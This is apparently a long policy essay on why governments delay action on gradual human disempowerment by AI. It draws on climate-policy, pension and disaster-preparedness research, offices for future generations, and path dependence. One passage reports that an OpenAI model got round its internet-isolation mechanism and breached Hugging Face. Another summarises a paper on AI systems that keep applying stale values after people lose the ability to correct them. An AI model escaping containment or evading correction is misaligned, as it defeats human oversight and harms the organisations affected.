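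The proposal also depends on the states that Chatham House considers deadlocked. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the US and China to take part. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the talks stall, Britain may end up waiting for other countries before using powers it already has.

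### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks serious international rules may become possible only after a disaster. The Chernobyl accident led to international nuclear safety norms and duties to disclose information, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had understood both dangers for years, but resistance to regulation gave way only when the harm was plain. Chatham House thinks the quality of rules made after a crisis depends largely on whether somebody has prepared them beforehand, because frightened governments decide quickly.

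The events of 2026 are a small test of whether frightening incidents change what developers have to do. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In one of them, an OpenAI model got round a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the accord asks developers for internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. She adds that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". So the incidents, none of them on the scale of Chernobyl, forced little change on the companies.

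The prospects are worse for gradual disempowerment, because it may never produce a disaster like Chernobyl. Ministry staff and voters could lose their influence gradually, with no single day marking the loss. A different kind of disaster might lead to regulation, but governments would probably write rules about that disaster. After a cyberattack, for example, they would strengthen cyber defences. Anyone who wanted to protect human influence would need to have a proposal ready that also addressed the immediate emergency.

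### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that a model needs to run. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, even if a government orders it to withdraw the model.

Chatham House observes that private companies increasingly control access to the leading models, even as less capable AI spreads around the world. How much open-weight models weaken that control depends on how long they take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

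A restriction that covers only closed models delays the spread of a capability by roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. If the leading companies paused for longer than that, open developers would catch up with them if they kept up their pace. They might slow down, since followers often learn from the models that leaders release. Even so, a policy that relies on a handful of American companies to hold back gains little time if the lag is short.

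Open weights both help and harm human influence. They stop a few developers from deciding who may use advanced AI and on what terms, but they also make it easier for a company or government to automate without anyone's permission. An authority that wanted to slow this automation would have to regulate the users.

### Authority within states

Governments already regulate many of those users. They license insurers, supervise banks and decide how their own ministries work. An insurance regulator could require a person to review every rejected claim, and the rule would apply whether the insurer used Claude, a downloaded model or a program it wrote itself. Levin and colleagues saw a similar possibility in climate policy, where US states and Canadian provinces set up their own carbon markets. They expected action wherever somebody had enough authority to take it.

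Power over developers is much weaker. Chatham House cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. When Britain announced its AI institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Regulators struggle to hire people with the necessary skills, and many cannot force a company to reveal how it trained or tested a model. US politicians also disagree about whether federal law should prevent states from making their own rules.

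Rules on users avoid some of these difficulties, but they involve many separate regulators. An insurance regulator has no power over courts or newspapers, and no regulator is responsible for human influence as a whole. Each regulator also has a reason to hesitate, because a strict rule raises costs for local firms while competitors abroad keep automating.

The third feature therefore applies fully to the development of frontier models, where no authority can bind both American and Chinese companies, and to open weights once they are public. It applies only partly to the use of AI inside a country, where a government usually has the legal power to keep people involved in decisions but may lack the will to accept the drawbacks before the harm is visible.

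## Why governments put off long-term risks, and when they do not

A government with the power to keep people involved in decisions may still put off using it. Such delay is the fourth feature of a super wicked problem. It may come from impatience or from doubt that a promised benefit will ever arrive, and a remedy for impatience may do nothing about doubt.

### How a good plan loses its appeal

With a steady discount rate, a benefit loses the same proportion of its value for each year of waiting, so a plan that looks worthwhile today will still look worthwhile when the time comes to carry it out. Many people instead give extra weight to whatever happens now, which makes their preferences time-inconsistent, meaning that they change their minds merely because time has passed.

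A common model of this behaviour multiplies a payoff t years away by β × δᵗ, while a payoff today keeps its full value. The ordinary yearly discount factor is δ (delta), and β (beta) is a single markdown on everything that is not immediate. Suppose that β is 0.6 and δ is 0.97, and that a government is considering a reform with a cost of 10 in year 4 and a benefit of 15 in year 9. Today, the cost weighs 0.6 × 0.97⁴ × 10, or 5.3, and the benefit weighs 0.6 × 0.97⁹ × 15, or 6.8, so the government promises the reform. In year 4, the cost is immediate and weighs the full 10, while the benefit is five years away and weighs 7.7, so the government backs out even though it has learned nothing new.

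The table compares this government with one that has no bias towards the present, for which β is 1.

| Time of decision | β | Weight of cost | Weight of benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | Go ahead |
| Year 4 | 0.6 | 10 | 7.7 | Back out |
| Today | 1 | 8.9 | 11.4 | Go ahead |
| Year 4 | 1 | 10 | 12.9 | Go ahead |

People who expect to change their minds can commit themselves in advance. Levin and colleagues describe a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she knows she will crave them. In the example above, a penalty of more than 2.3, imposed as soon as the government backed out in year 4, would hold it to its plan. If the penalty came a year later, the government would discount it like any other future loss, so it would have to exceed 3.9.

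Voters seem to like committing now to policies that start later. In an experiment described in *A tragedy of the horizons*, 1,000 American adults considered twelve versions of a carbon tax, and support was highest when they could commit in advance to a tax that started a few years later. They also preferred distant, ambitious targets, such as carbon neutrality by 2050, to halving emissions by 2030. The participants' own discounting of the future, which the researchers measured separately, accounted for a large part of these preferences. But nobody in the experiment had to pay the tax, so the results do not show whether support would last until the tax began.

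The model also treats a government as one person. In practice, the minister who has to pay for the reform in year 4 may belong to a party that opposed it from the start, and she can cancel it without being impatient. Some delay is also sensible. Levin and colleagues mention the hope that cheaper technology will make later action less costly, and AI regulators who wait will at least know more about what AI does. For both reasons, a broken promise is weak evidence that a government is impatient.

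### What Levin and colleagues mean by "irrational"

Levin and colleagues call a response to climate change irrational when it falls short of what climate scientists say is necessary, so their charge does not depend on β. By this definition, whether a country is acting rationally depends on how fast it cuts its emissions, however patient its citizens are. They even suggest that arguments over the right discount rate may contribute to the irrational response.

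The definition is usable for climate change because governments had broadly accepted that warming should stay below 2°C, and scientists could estimate how soon emissions had to peak. The benchmark was only partly scientific, because researchers can estimate the harm from two degrees of warming, but somebody still has to judge how much of it is acceptable.

Human influence still has no such benchmark. No government has set a limit on how much of it people may lose, and researchers disagree about whether such a loss is likely. A government that does little about gradual disempowerment may be making a serious mistake, but it is not irrational in Levin and colleagues' sense. It may share Jedlička's doubts about the danger, or think the benefits of automation are worth the risk.

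A narrower charge, that a government has fallen short of a standard it set for itself, can apply to AI. Burnham's government, for example, wants humans always to keep control of AI, yet it has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law. Its conduct would match the worked example if it promised the law for a certain year and postponed it whenever that year came near, but a single decision to try diplomacy first is not enough. To support the charge, critics would need a record of dated promises, and governments have made very few about human influence.

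### When governments do invest in the future

Governments do sometimes accept costs now for larger public benefits later, which political scientists call policy investment. The political scientist Alan Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term*, examined when they do so by comparing the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions suit the purpose because a government can raise contributions decades before anybody draws the benefit. Jonathan Boston, a policy scholar from New Zealand, summarises the conditions that Jacobs found:

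- Electoral safety: leaders expect to survive the next election even though voters notice the cost now and pay little attention to the later benefit.
- Expected long-term returns: leaders believe the policy will pay off, although its distant effects are hard to predict.
- Institutional capacity: leaders can bring organised groups to accept a bargain over time, when each group would rather shift the cost to somebody else.

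The US Congress twice made a long-term investment of this kind, in 1977 and 1983, when it reformed the Social Security pension system to build up a surplus for later retirees. Leaders can also reduce the political risk of painful reforms by delaying their effects. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) describes how Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan both scheduled their deepest pension cuts to begin more than a decade after the cuts became law.

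Those delays look like the one in the worked example, but the cuts were already law, so a later government had to act to stop them. A typical climate promise takes effect only if a later government acts, so that government can break it by doing nothing.

### Why voters discount the future

Electoral safety depends on how voters treat distant benefits. Jacobs and Matthews tested this in February 2008 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,067 Americans. All respondents read a short briefing on Social Security's coming financial problems. If nobody acted, they read, taxes would eventually rise by $300 a year and benefits would fall by the same amount. A reform would avoid this by imposing much smaller tax rises and benefit cuts immediately. The researchers randomly varied whether the problems would start, and the reform would therefore begin to help, in 5, 10 or 40 years.

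Most respondents opposed the reform whenever its benefit would arrive. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away, roughly the difference that a college degree made. This is a real but moderate effect for 35 more years of delay. Raising the later benefit to compensate for the delay made no detectable difference, although in the economists' formula a large enough benefit makes up for any wait.

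Respondents' trust in government seemed to matter more than their patience. Among those who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, delaying the benefit from 5 to 40 years reduced willingness to pay for the reform by 18 points out of 100. Among those who thought it wasted less, timing had no detectable effect.

This result is weaker than it first appears. It came from one question about waste, part of a standard three-question measure of trust in government. Neither the full measure nor the other two questions showed anything similar. The effect was clear only when the researchers asked people whether they would pay, and the 18-point figure comes from participants who had read nothing about the reform's chances of success. The researchers also tried to change people's confidence directly by telling some of them that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely affected what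 they believed. The finding therefore rests on comparing people who already differed in trust and may have differed in other ways too.

In their survey study *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews attribute much of citizens' bias towards the present to uncertainty about whether policies will work in the long run and whether politicians will keep their commitments. They found little evidence of impatience. Not every later experiment has found that trust matters in this way, and uncertainty is hard to separate from impatience. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the usual survey questions mix up people's attitudes to waiting with their attitudes to risk.

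The distinction affects what would persuade people. In year 4 of the worked example, a citizen with no bias towards the present compares a cost of 10 with a benefit that is worth 12.9 to her if it arrives. If she thinks the chance of that is below 78%, she will oppose the reform, and she would have opposed it in year 0 for the same reason. A penalty for cancelling the payment would not persuade her, because it makes only the cost more certain. She needs a reason to believe that later governments will deliver the benefit.

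Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, developed this into a theory that support for public investment depends on the institutions that will carry it out. A rule that later governments cannot easily undo might therefore attract supporters as well as survive its opponents, as long as it protects what citizens were promised.

### Why relief wins votes and preparation does not

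People may not vote the way they answer surveys. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with county-level results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, following each county over time and allowing for national swings. When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, brought no detectable gain.

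Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. Those are averages, so the next project might save less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra titled their paper "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy", but they doubted that shortsightedness explained why voters did not reward spending on preparedness. Even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes. Direct relief payments to individuals did win votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters seem to have responded more to whether they were paid directly than to how soon the benefits came.

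Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that election results cannot show what voters want if voters never hear about preparedness. They instead surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and found that 69% put prevention before relief, while 20% did the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When respondents judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for their plans, spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A 2023 survey also found a strong preference for prevention, so the pandemic alone does not explain the preference.

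People judging imaginary governors are told what those governors did, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found that voters had approved 82% of state referendums on disaster preparedness, against 75% of comparable referendums. But only eleven were on preparedness, and one more defeat would have put the rate below the average. The evidence fits best with voters who favour prevention when it is put to them but otherwise seldom notice it. Politicians may underestimate this support. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor report that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief, and Gilens and colleagues cite their finding that state legislators wrongly believe otherwise.

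Electoral safety may be the easiest of Jacobs's conditions to meet for slow AI risk. A government could probably require insurers to have a person review rejected claims without losing votes. The rule might raise premiums a little, but it would cost most voters far less than a pension cut, and the public was not friendly to the AI industry in 2026.

An insurance regulation that keeps people in decision-making roles might win a government no votes. If Healy and Malhotra are right that voters reward cheques, governments will gain more by sending money to people whose jobs AI has taken. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments lose some of their hold over the state, so electoral incentives could favour a measure that relieves hardship but does little for human influence. Gilens and colleagues' findings suggest that politicians could publicise the preventive rule and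 claim credit for it, but they would have to make it as noticeable as a payment into somebody's bank account.

### Predicting what early action would achieve

Expected returns are a much larger obstacle, because nobody can tell a minister how much a given rule would save. Even pension forecasts differ, though planners know roughly how many workers will retire in 30 years. In 2007, Social Security's trustees projected that its fund would run dry in 2041, while critics expected trouble within about a decade. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on flood defences because floods happen often, in many places, with and without defences. There is no comparable set of countries in which some lost human influence and others protected it.

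In *Long Problems* (2024), the Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale examines problems whose causes and effects span more than one generation. He argues that action is most useful early, but support for it tends to arrive after the best time has passed, because the danger is at first uncertain and few people feel it. He adds that future people cannot defend their interests in today's politics, and that institutions built for an early stage of a problem tend to persist after the problem has changed. His remedies include better foresight, policy experiments, bodies that act on behalf of future people, and long-term goals that governments regularly revisit.

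Hale's points about early action and about institutions that fall behind both fit gradual disempowerment closely, the second because AI may change much faster than the climate does. But people could lose their influence within one generation, in which case many of those affected are already adults with votes and jobs. They may be poorly informed about the danger, but they can speak for themselves now, unlike the people who will live with the climate of 2126. This makes AI politically easier than Hale's typical case, as long as people act while they still have influence.

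### Whether institutions can keep their capacity to act

Jacobs's last condition concerns organised groups. In his account, a group that faces a future loss can either accept a cost now or try to shift the loss onto others, and it usually prefers the second. AI companies have many ways to do this. A developer can support rules that mainly burden its competitors, and a business that uses AI can argue that the developer is responsible. A government needs to be strong enough to impose a bargain on them all, but its regulators are short of staff, computing power and information.

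Governments could also weaken themselves by delegating to AI. Subramanyam Sahoo, in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes three processes that reinforce each other:

1. Information systems that compete for attention push officials towards dramatic events and away from slow dangers.
2. Agencies move their experts from prevention to emergencies, and eventually cannot do preventive work even if they want to.
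3. AI systems go on applying the values that people gave them at the start, after those people have changed their minds and lost the ability to correct them.

The paper is conceptual, and its simulation adds little evidence because the main equation assumes the result. Each year, an institution loses up to 8% of its remaining capacity, depending on how many decisions it delegates, and a further 9% if its staff do not use their judgement. The equation includes no way to regain capacity, such as retraining staff, so continued delegation is bound to produce a steady decline. An institution that delegated everything would lose half its capacity in about four years, and one that delegated more modestly would also keep declining, but more slowly. Sahoo reports that an irreversible loss occurs under every set of numbers he tried, after 8 to 50 years.

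Sahoo's one historical test uses the US federal budget. He calculates that preventive spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. He gives those sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are correct, most of the decline must have had causes other than advanced AI. The idea that officials lose skills they no longer practise is still plausible, and it would make delay more harmful, because a government that waited might have fewer people able to carry out a reform. Testing it would require evidence from agencies that have handed decisions to AI.

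### Offices that speak for the future

Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for preventive work, so that politicians could change them only with a supermajority, and requiring people to deliberate over the most important decisions. Several countries have tried a related remedy, creating offices to represent future generations.

| Office | Started | Powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | Members of parliament study long-term issues and answer the government's report on the future, but rarely handle bills | Parliament made it permanent in 2000 |
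| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 2016 | Advises public bodies and reviews their conduct, but cannot overrule them | It outlasted its first commissioner |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 | Could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and later abolished it |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008 | Could investigate complaints, intervene in court and seek to halt harmful projects | Parliament replaced it with a deputy ombudsman who had weaker powers, from 2012 |

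Only the two offices that could most easily obstruct a government lost their independence or disappeared. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and each had its own politics. Hungary's new government, for example, was bringing many independent bodies under closer control at the time. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because ministers have a reason to get rid of an office that can hold up a bill, and the future generations it protects cannot vote to save it.

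Advice can still have some effect. The Welsh commissioner opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister cancelled it. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. Finland's committee gives members of parliament, some of whom later become ministers, a reason to learn about distant problems. Neither body can make a government accept a burden it wants to avoid, so they do more to help governments foresee problems than to prevent the change of mind in year 4.

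FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, says in a review of Boston's book on the subject that he sees no single remedy. It suggests that Britain could use the House of Lords, whose members do not face elections. This might protect a long-term policy from impatient voters, but it is an awkward way to protect human influence, because voting is one of the main forms of that influence.

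Sahoo's supermajority rule would not have saved the Hungarian office either, because the governing parties had won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution on their own. An office that defended people's role in decisions would have one advantage over its predecessors, since the clerks, doctors and claimants with an interest in keeping it are alive now and could campaign for it.

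## Forward reasoning and the three questions to ask of a policy

A government setting up an office to protect human influence would want to know beforehand whether the office would last like Finland's committee or fail like Israel's commission. Levin and colleagues doubt that the usual tools of policy analysis can answer that. They propose forward reasoning, which traces how a policy could unfold through chains of causes and contingencies instead of predicting one outcome.

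### What is wrong with the usual tools

Cost-benefit analysts compare several policies against one goal, such as efficiency, or a weighted set of goals. Levin and colleagues object that this assumes a fairly predictable world and treats people's preferences as fixed, when a policy can change both what people want and who has the power to get it. Many economists, for example, prefer a carbon tax to tradable emission permits because it is simpler and more efficient. But a carbon tax tends to spread its benefits thinly and concentrate its costs, so it can create stronger opponents than supporters. Levin and colleagues would also ask which policy is more likely to win loyal supporters.

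A narrow comparison can also miss causes outside the policy field. American schools rely on local property taxes, so families who can afford it move to suburbs with well-funded schools and drive further to work. An analyst estimating how a petrol tax would affect emissions would probably not consider how schools are funded.

Cost-benefit analysts could answer part of this criticism by multiplying a policy's benefits by its chance of surviving. They would still have to estimate that chance, most obviously from past cases, which Levin and colleagues also distrust. People change their behaviour in response to what governments do, so a pattern that held before may not hold again. Statistical studies of many cases also tend to hide the sequence of events that produced each result.

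Their alternative comes from an article that Bernstein, one of the four, wrote in 2000 with Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber. It recommended that social scientists take evolutionary biology as their model rather than Newtonian physics. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead, but biologists can only explain how a species arose after the fact, because so much depended on accidents. Levin and colleagues therefore want analysts to consider several possible futures and write a plot line for each, in which every event leads to the next through a causal mechanism that others can examine. Analysts should also look for contingencies, such as an election or a recession, that could change the course of events.

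The same four scholars later complained, in *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), that five decades of well-funded research had produced very few reliable theories of international relations. They called even the best generalisations, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight, "close to trivial". This argument against learning from past cases is weaker in domestic policy, where a problem such as flooding may recur many times. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable history, so the argument for forward reasoning is stronger there.

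### The three questions

Bernstein and his co-authors mainly wanted to explain events, whereas Levin and colleagues want to choose policies and ask three diagnostic questions about any proposal.

| Question | Name for the effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What would make the policy difficult to reverse immediately? | Immediate stickiness | Useful |
| What would increase support over time among the people it first covers? | Entrenchment | Prerequisite |
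| What would bring new groups to support it? | Expansion | Prerequisite |

Levin and colleagues say that immediate stickiness only buys time, and that a policy can do without it if support starts growing quickly, so the method is not mainly about laws that nobody can repeal. A constitutional clause that is losing supporters is in a worse position than an ordinary regulation that gains new ones every year, because a large enough majority can rewrite the constitution itself, as one did in Hungary.

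Stickiness and entrenchment counter the tendency to abandon a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. Expansion partly makes up for the lack of a central authority, because a policy can spread from one place to another without anyone requiring it.

Entrenchment and expansion can also conflict. The oil companies BP and Shell supported emissions trading early on, and BP wanted any future scheme to reward the cuts it had already made. Yet both later lobbied against European fuel rules that would have penalised oil from Canada's tar sands. Banks that trade permits are more dependable allies, since they earn more as the market grows. A designer should therefore look for first supporters who gain when others join, and avoid any who profit from keeping others out.

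In 2021 Auld and colleagues added a fourth question, which they said their earlier work had implied: do these effects serve the outcome the policy's designers wanted? Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Thailand installed foot-operated lifts because scientists thought the virus spread easily on surfaces. When later research cast doubt on this, the money was already spent. A rule to protect human influence could fail in a similar way. If it required a person to sign every decision, signing might become routine and stay popular long after people had stopped reading what they signed.

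### Four kinds of policy change

Levin and colleagues took a table of policy change from Cashore and Howlett's *Punctuating Which Equilibrium* (2007). The table sorts changes by size and by whether they are cumulative, meaning that they keep moving policy away from where it started.

| | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cumulative** | Classic paradigmatic: one big reform that lasts | Progressive incremental: small steps in the same direction that add up |
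| **Not cumulative** | Faux paradigmatic: an apparently big reform that is later reversed | Classic incremental: small changes back and forth |

An earlier version, by Robert Durant and Paul Diehl, sorted changes by size and speed. Howlett and Cashore (2007) argued in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* that direction matters more than size. They cite studies of farming policy, where governments kept adjusting subsidies, and of Italian public administration, where governments kept adjusting rules on hiring and staff. In both, small changes built up over the years until the original policy was unrecognisable.

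Anthropic's promise to pause looked like a large change in 2023 but turned out to be a faux paradigmatic one. The table's main limitation is that nobody could have been sure of this when the company made the promise. Howlett and Cashore themselves ask how many years must pass before anyone can tell which way a policy is moving. The table is therefore more useful for describing what happened than for choosing what to do.

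### Small steps or one large reform

Levin and colleagues favour progressive incremental change. They argue that a "big bang" policy, which requires everyone to change their behaviour at once, usually fails to win enough support. If it does pass, the shock can disrupt compliance and derail even a well-designed policy. Policymakers also rarely plan how to make such a policy stricter later. Levin and colleagues disagree here with Lazarus, who wanted a climate law that would bind later lawmakers.

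Small changes are also easier to make, because officials have more freedom over details than over goals. An agency can lower a speed limit from 60 to 55 miles an hour without reopening the question of whether to reduce traffic deaths. A congressional committee can settle important details without overcoming a filibuster in the Senate. In an example from Levin and colleagues, a House committee added a clause to the American health reforms that let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26. The clause immediately created a group of people who wanted to keep it.

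The opposing case is that a short deadline leaves no time for small steps. Suppose a modest rule covers 5% of the decisions that matter, and its coverage doubles every three years. A large reform would cover 80% immediately, but has only a one-in-four chance of passing and surviving. If the goal is to cover half of those decisions within five years, the modest rule will fail, because it will have reached only 16%. The large reform is the better bet, even though it will probably fail. If 15 years are available, the modest rule is better, because it will pass 50% after about ten.

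These numbers assume that policies spread steadily, which favours small steps, but real policies seldom do. A clause in the Endangered Species Act of 1973, for example, did not transform logging in the Pacific Northwest until the 1990s. The numbers also leave out the backlash that a failed attempt at large reform might cause, which favours large reform. Levin and colleagues accept that timing can rule out a gradual approach. They warn against relying on changes in social norms, such as those against slavery or public smoking, which can take decades or centuries. They say an analyst must show that small steps could change behaviour before time runs out, but they do not show that such steps exist for every super wicked problem.

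Pandemics are a harder test, because governments may have only days to act. Auld and colleagues propose building institutions beforehand that keep a fixed objective but adjust their methods as evidence arrives, much as a central bank changes interest rates to meet an inflation target. South Korea had strengthened its disease agency after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and it changed its rules quickly when COVID-19 arrived. This approach is reasonable for a danger that comes in repeated outbreaks, but it is less reassuring for gradual disempowerment, because people may not get a first case that they can survive and learn from.

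Nobody knows the deadline for human influence, so an analyst cannot choose an approach to fit it. She can calculate how late a small policy could start and still work, and also prepare a larger reform in case a crisis makes one possible.

### A procedure for an analyst

An analyst could follow Levin and colleagues' method in eight steps, though they do not set it out as a list. The example here is a rule requiring insurers to have a person review every claim that an AI system rejects.

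1. State the outcome and the deadline. People should be able to get a wrong decision overturned, and the rule must take effect while insurers still employ staff who can assess claims.
2. Find out what is already hard to change and who can act now. An insurance regulator might be able to issue the rule under its existing powers.
3. Describe the first step, and list who gains and who pays. Claimants and reviewers gain, while insurers pay.
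4. Trace what would make reversal immediately difficult. The regulator might have to hold a public consultation before it could withdraw the rule.
5. Trace how the first supporters could become more committed. Claimants who win on review may defend the rule, and reviewers may form a professional association.
6. Trace how other groups could join without driving away the first. People refused a bank loan might demand the same right, and insurers might want the rule to cover their competitors too.
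7. List the contingencies, such as a change of government or a sharp fall in the price of AI, and write several futures, including some in which the policy fails.
8. Compare the pace with the deadline. If even the favourable future comes too late, combine the rule with other policies or look for a larger reform.

The mechanisms in steps 4 to 6 matter most, and Levin and colleagues draw four of them from research on path dependence.

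### Plausible logics are cheap

The method's weak point is its low standard of proof. Levin and colleagues ask whether a policy has a "plausible logic" for gaining support, and a clever analyst can write one for almost any policy. They suggest, for example, that schools for solar-panel installers would produce skilled workers who then campaign for greener policies. But the graduates might just as plausibly take ordinary electrical jobs and never campaign. Answering the three questions does not show which outcome is more likely.

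Adding detail to a story can make it feel more convincing while making it less probable. If a plot line has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 33% chance of happening.

Such a story is also hard to prove wrong. The economist John Quiggin (2002) observed that scenarios are conditional forecasts whose conditions are rarely met exactly. If the installers never campaign, the analyst can blame a recession that the plot line did not include. One defence is that scenarios are not supposed to predict. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) describes them as a way for political scientists to notice emerging trends and find new research questions. That is a fair defence of brainstorming, but Levin and colleagues want governments to act on the results, and "every policy proposal is a prediction about how the future will transpire",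 according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*.

Their historical evidence has a related weakness. Research on path dependence began as an attempt to explain why certain policies and technologies had lasted, so it covers many survivors and cannot show how many small policies with equally good prospects disappeared. Levin and colleagues admit that most path-dependent processes start by accident and are as likely to worsen a super wicked problem as to solve it.

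One of Levin and colleagues' own cases shows how a good plot line can go wrong, because it described the people who wanted a law but not the opponents that enforcement would create. American timber companies and environmental groups together supported an amendment to the Lacey Act that let the government seize wood harvested in breach of another country's laws. Levin and colleagues recommend this kind of coalition between business and campaigners. But after the government took action against the guitar maker Gibson, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to weaken the law.

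### How to make a plot line testable

An analyst could guard against this by giving each step a date and a probability, defining failure in advance, and writing a rival plot line that starts from the same policy. For the insurance rule, the result might look like this.

| Effect | Dated prediction | Failure condition | Rival plot line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stickiness | The rule survives its first two years intact (80%) | The regulator suspends it or exempts a large insurer | Insurers win so many exemptions that the rule survives only on paper |
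| Entrenchment | Within three years, a group of claimants or reviewers campaigns to keep it (60%) | No group does | Reviewers approve whatever the AI recommends, so claimants see no benefit |
| Expansion | Within five years, a regulator in another industry adopts a similar rule (40%) | No regulator does | Insurers move claims work abroad, and other regulators decide that the rule drives business away |

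The percentages are invented, but even rough ones would let others check the analyst's record. If people hadn't written down numbers and dates, Todd couldn't have shown that most of them had underestimated AI. Failed predictions can also reveal a missing mechanism. *Limits to Growth*, a computer model from the 1970s, predicted severe shortages of most commodities by the 1990s. Quiggin notes that its weaknesses supported critics who said it had ignored how people respond to rising prices.

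Rival plot lines are most useful where they predict different observations. Suppose reviewers overturn 8% of rejected claims in the first year and almost none by the third. The reviewers may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved. The regulator could find out which by asking independent assessors to re-examine a random sample of the rejected claims.

None of this requires the general laws that Levin and colleagues distrust. The fate of the four offices for future generations suggests that past cases can still help an analyst set starting probabilities. An analyst who gave a new office with strong powers a 95% chance of lasting ten years would need to justify that estimate.

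These checks have limits. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a paper on national security, calls planning across several scenarios good practice but warns that the need for prediction will always exceed the ability to predict. Some tests also come too late to help, as when a policy needs ten years to win supporters but people have only eight years to act. The most useful predictions are therefore about the policy's first year or two, such as whether anyone who benefits from it has noticed that it exists.

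## How a small policy becomes hard to reverse

Levin and colleagues take their mechanisms from research on path dependence. Much of that research goes back to 1985, when the economist Paul David asked why people still used the QWERTY keyboard even though a rival layout, Dvorak, appeared more efficient. The keyboard illustrates four processes that can also keep a policy in place.

### Four processes

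The diagnostic question about reversal immediately after adoption concerns immediate stickiness, which comes from money already spent or from rules that make repeal difficult. A manufacturer that had built a factory for QWERTY machines would have lost much of its investment by switching, even in the first year. In politics the obstacle is often procedural. Most countries make their constitutions hard to amend, and the separation of powers makes American laws hard to repeal as well as to pass.

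Levin and colleagues call it "lock-in", using the term more narrowly than is common. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) uses it for a market that has settled on one option, however weak that option's position was at the start. The two meanings don't always apply to the same policy. A policy can be sticky on its first day and gone within ten years, while one that any minister could have cancelled at first can end up locked in by Arthur's definition.

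A policy can also become entrenched as reversal grows harder over time, which Levin and colleagues call a self-reinforcing process. Every typist who learned QWERTY had a skill to lose if employers changed keyboards, so a change became harder as the number of typists grew. Habits can have the same effect, because people may start doing something out of self-interest and come to regard it as proper.

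Such costs can outlast the investments that created them. None of the equipment that early nineteenth-century railways built for Stephenson's standard gauge is still in use, according to *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history. The gauge survives because railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so new equipment has to fit the old.

Benefits can rise over time as well as costs, an effect called "increasing returns". As more offices bought QWERTY machines, manufacturers earned more from making them. People who stay with a policy because leaving is expensive may merely put up with it, but people whose benefits are growing have a reason to campaign for it, which helps entrench it. Rising benefits also help a policy expand, because people it doesn't cover see what others are getting and ask for the same.

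In positive feedback, people who join later strengthen the support of those who joined earlier. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to the offices that already owned them, because those offices had more typists to choose from when hiring. This process explains both how support becomes entrenched and how it expands.

The typewriter story is disputed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. If they are right, people kept QWERTY because nothing much better was available. This matters to a designer who wants a good policy to last, because she needs to know whether early events can decide which option wins. A keyboard that might have won on its merits is poor evidence that they can.

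### The mathematics of early luck

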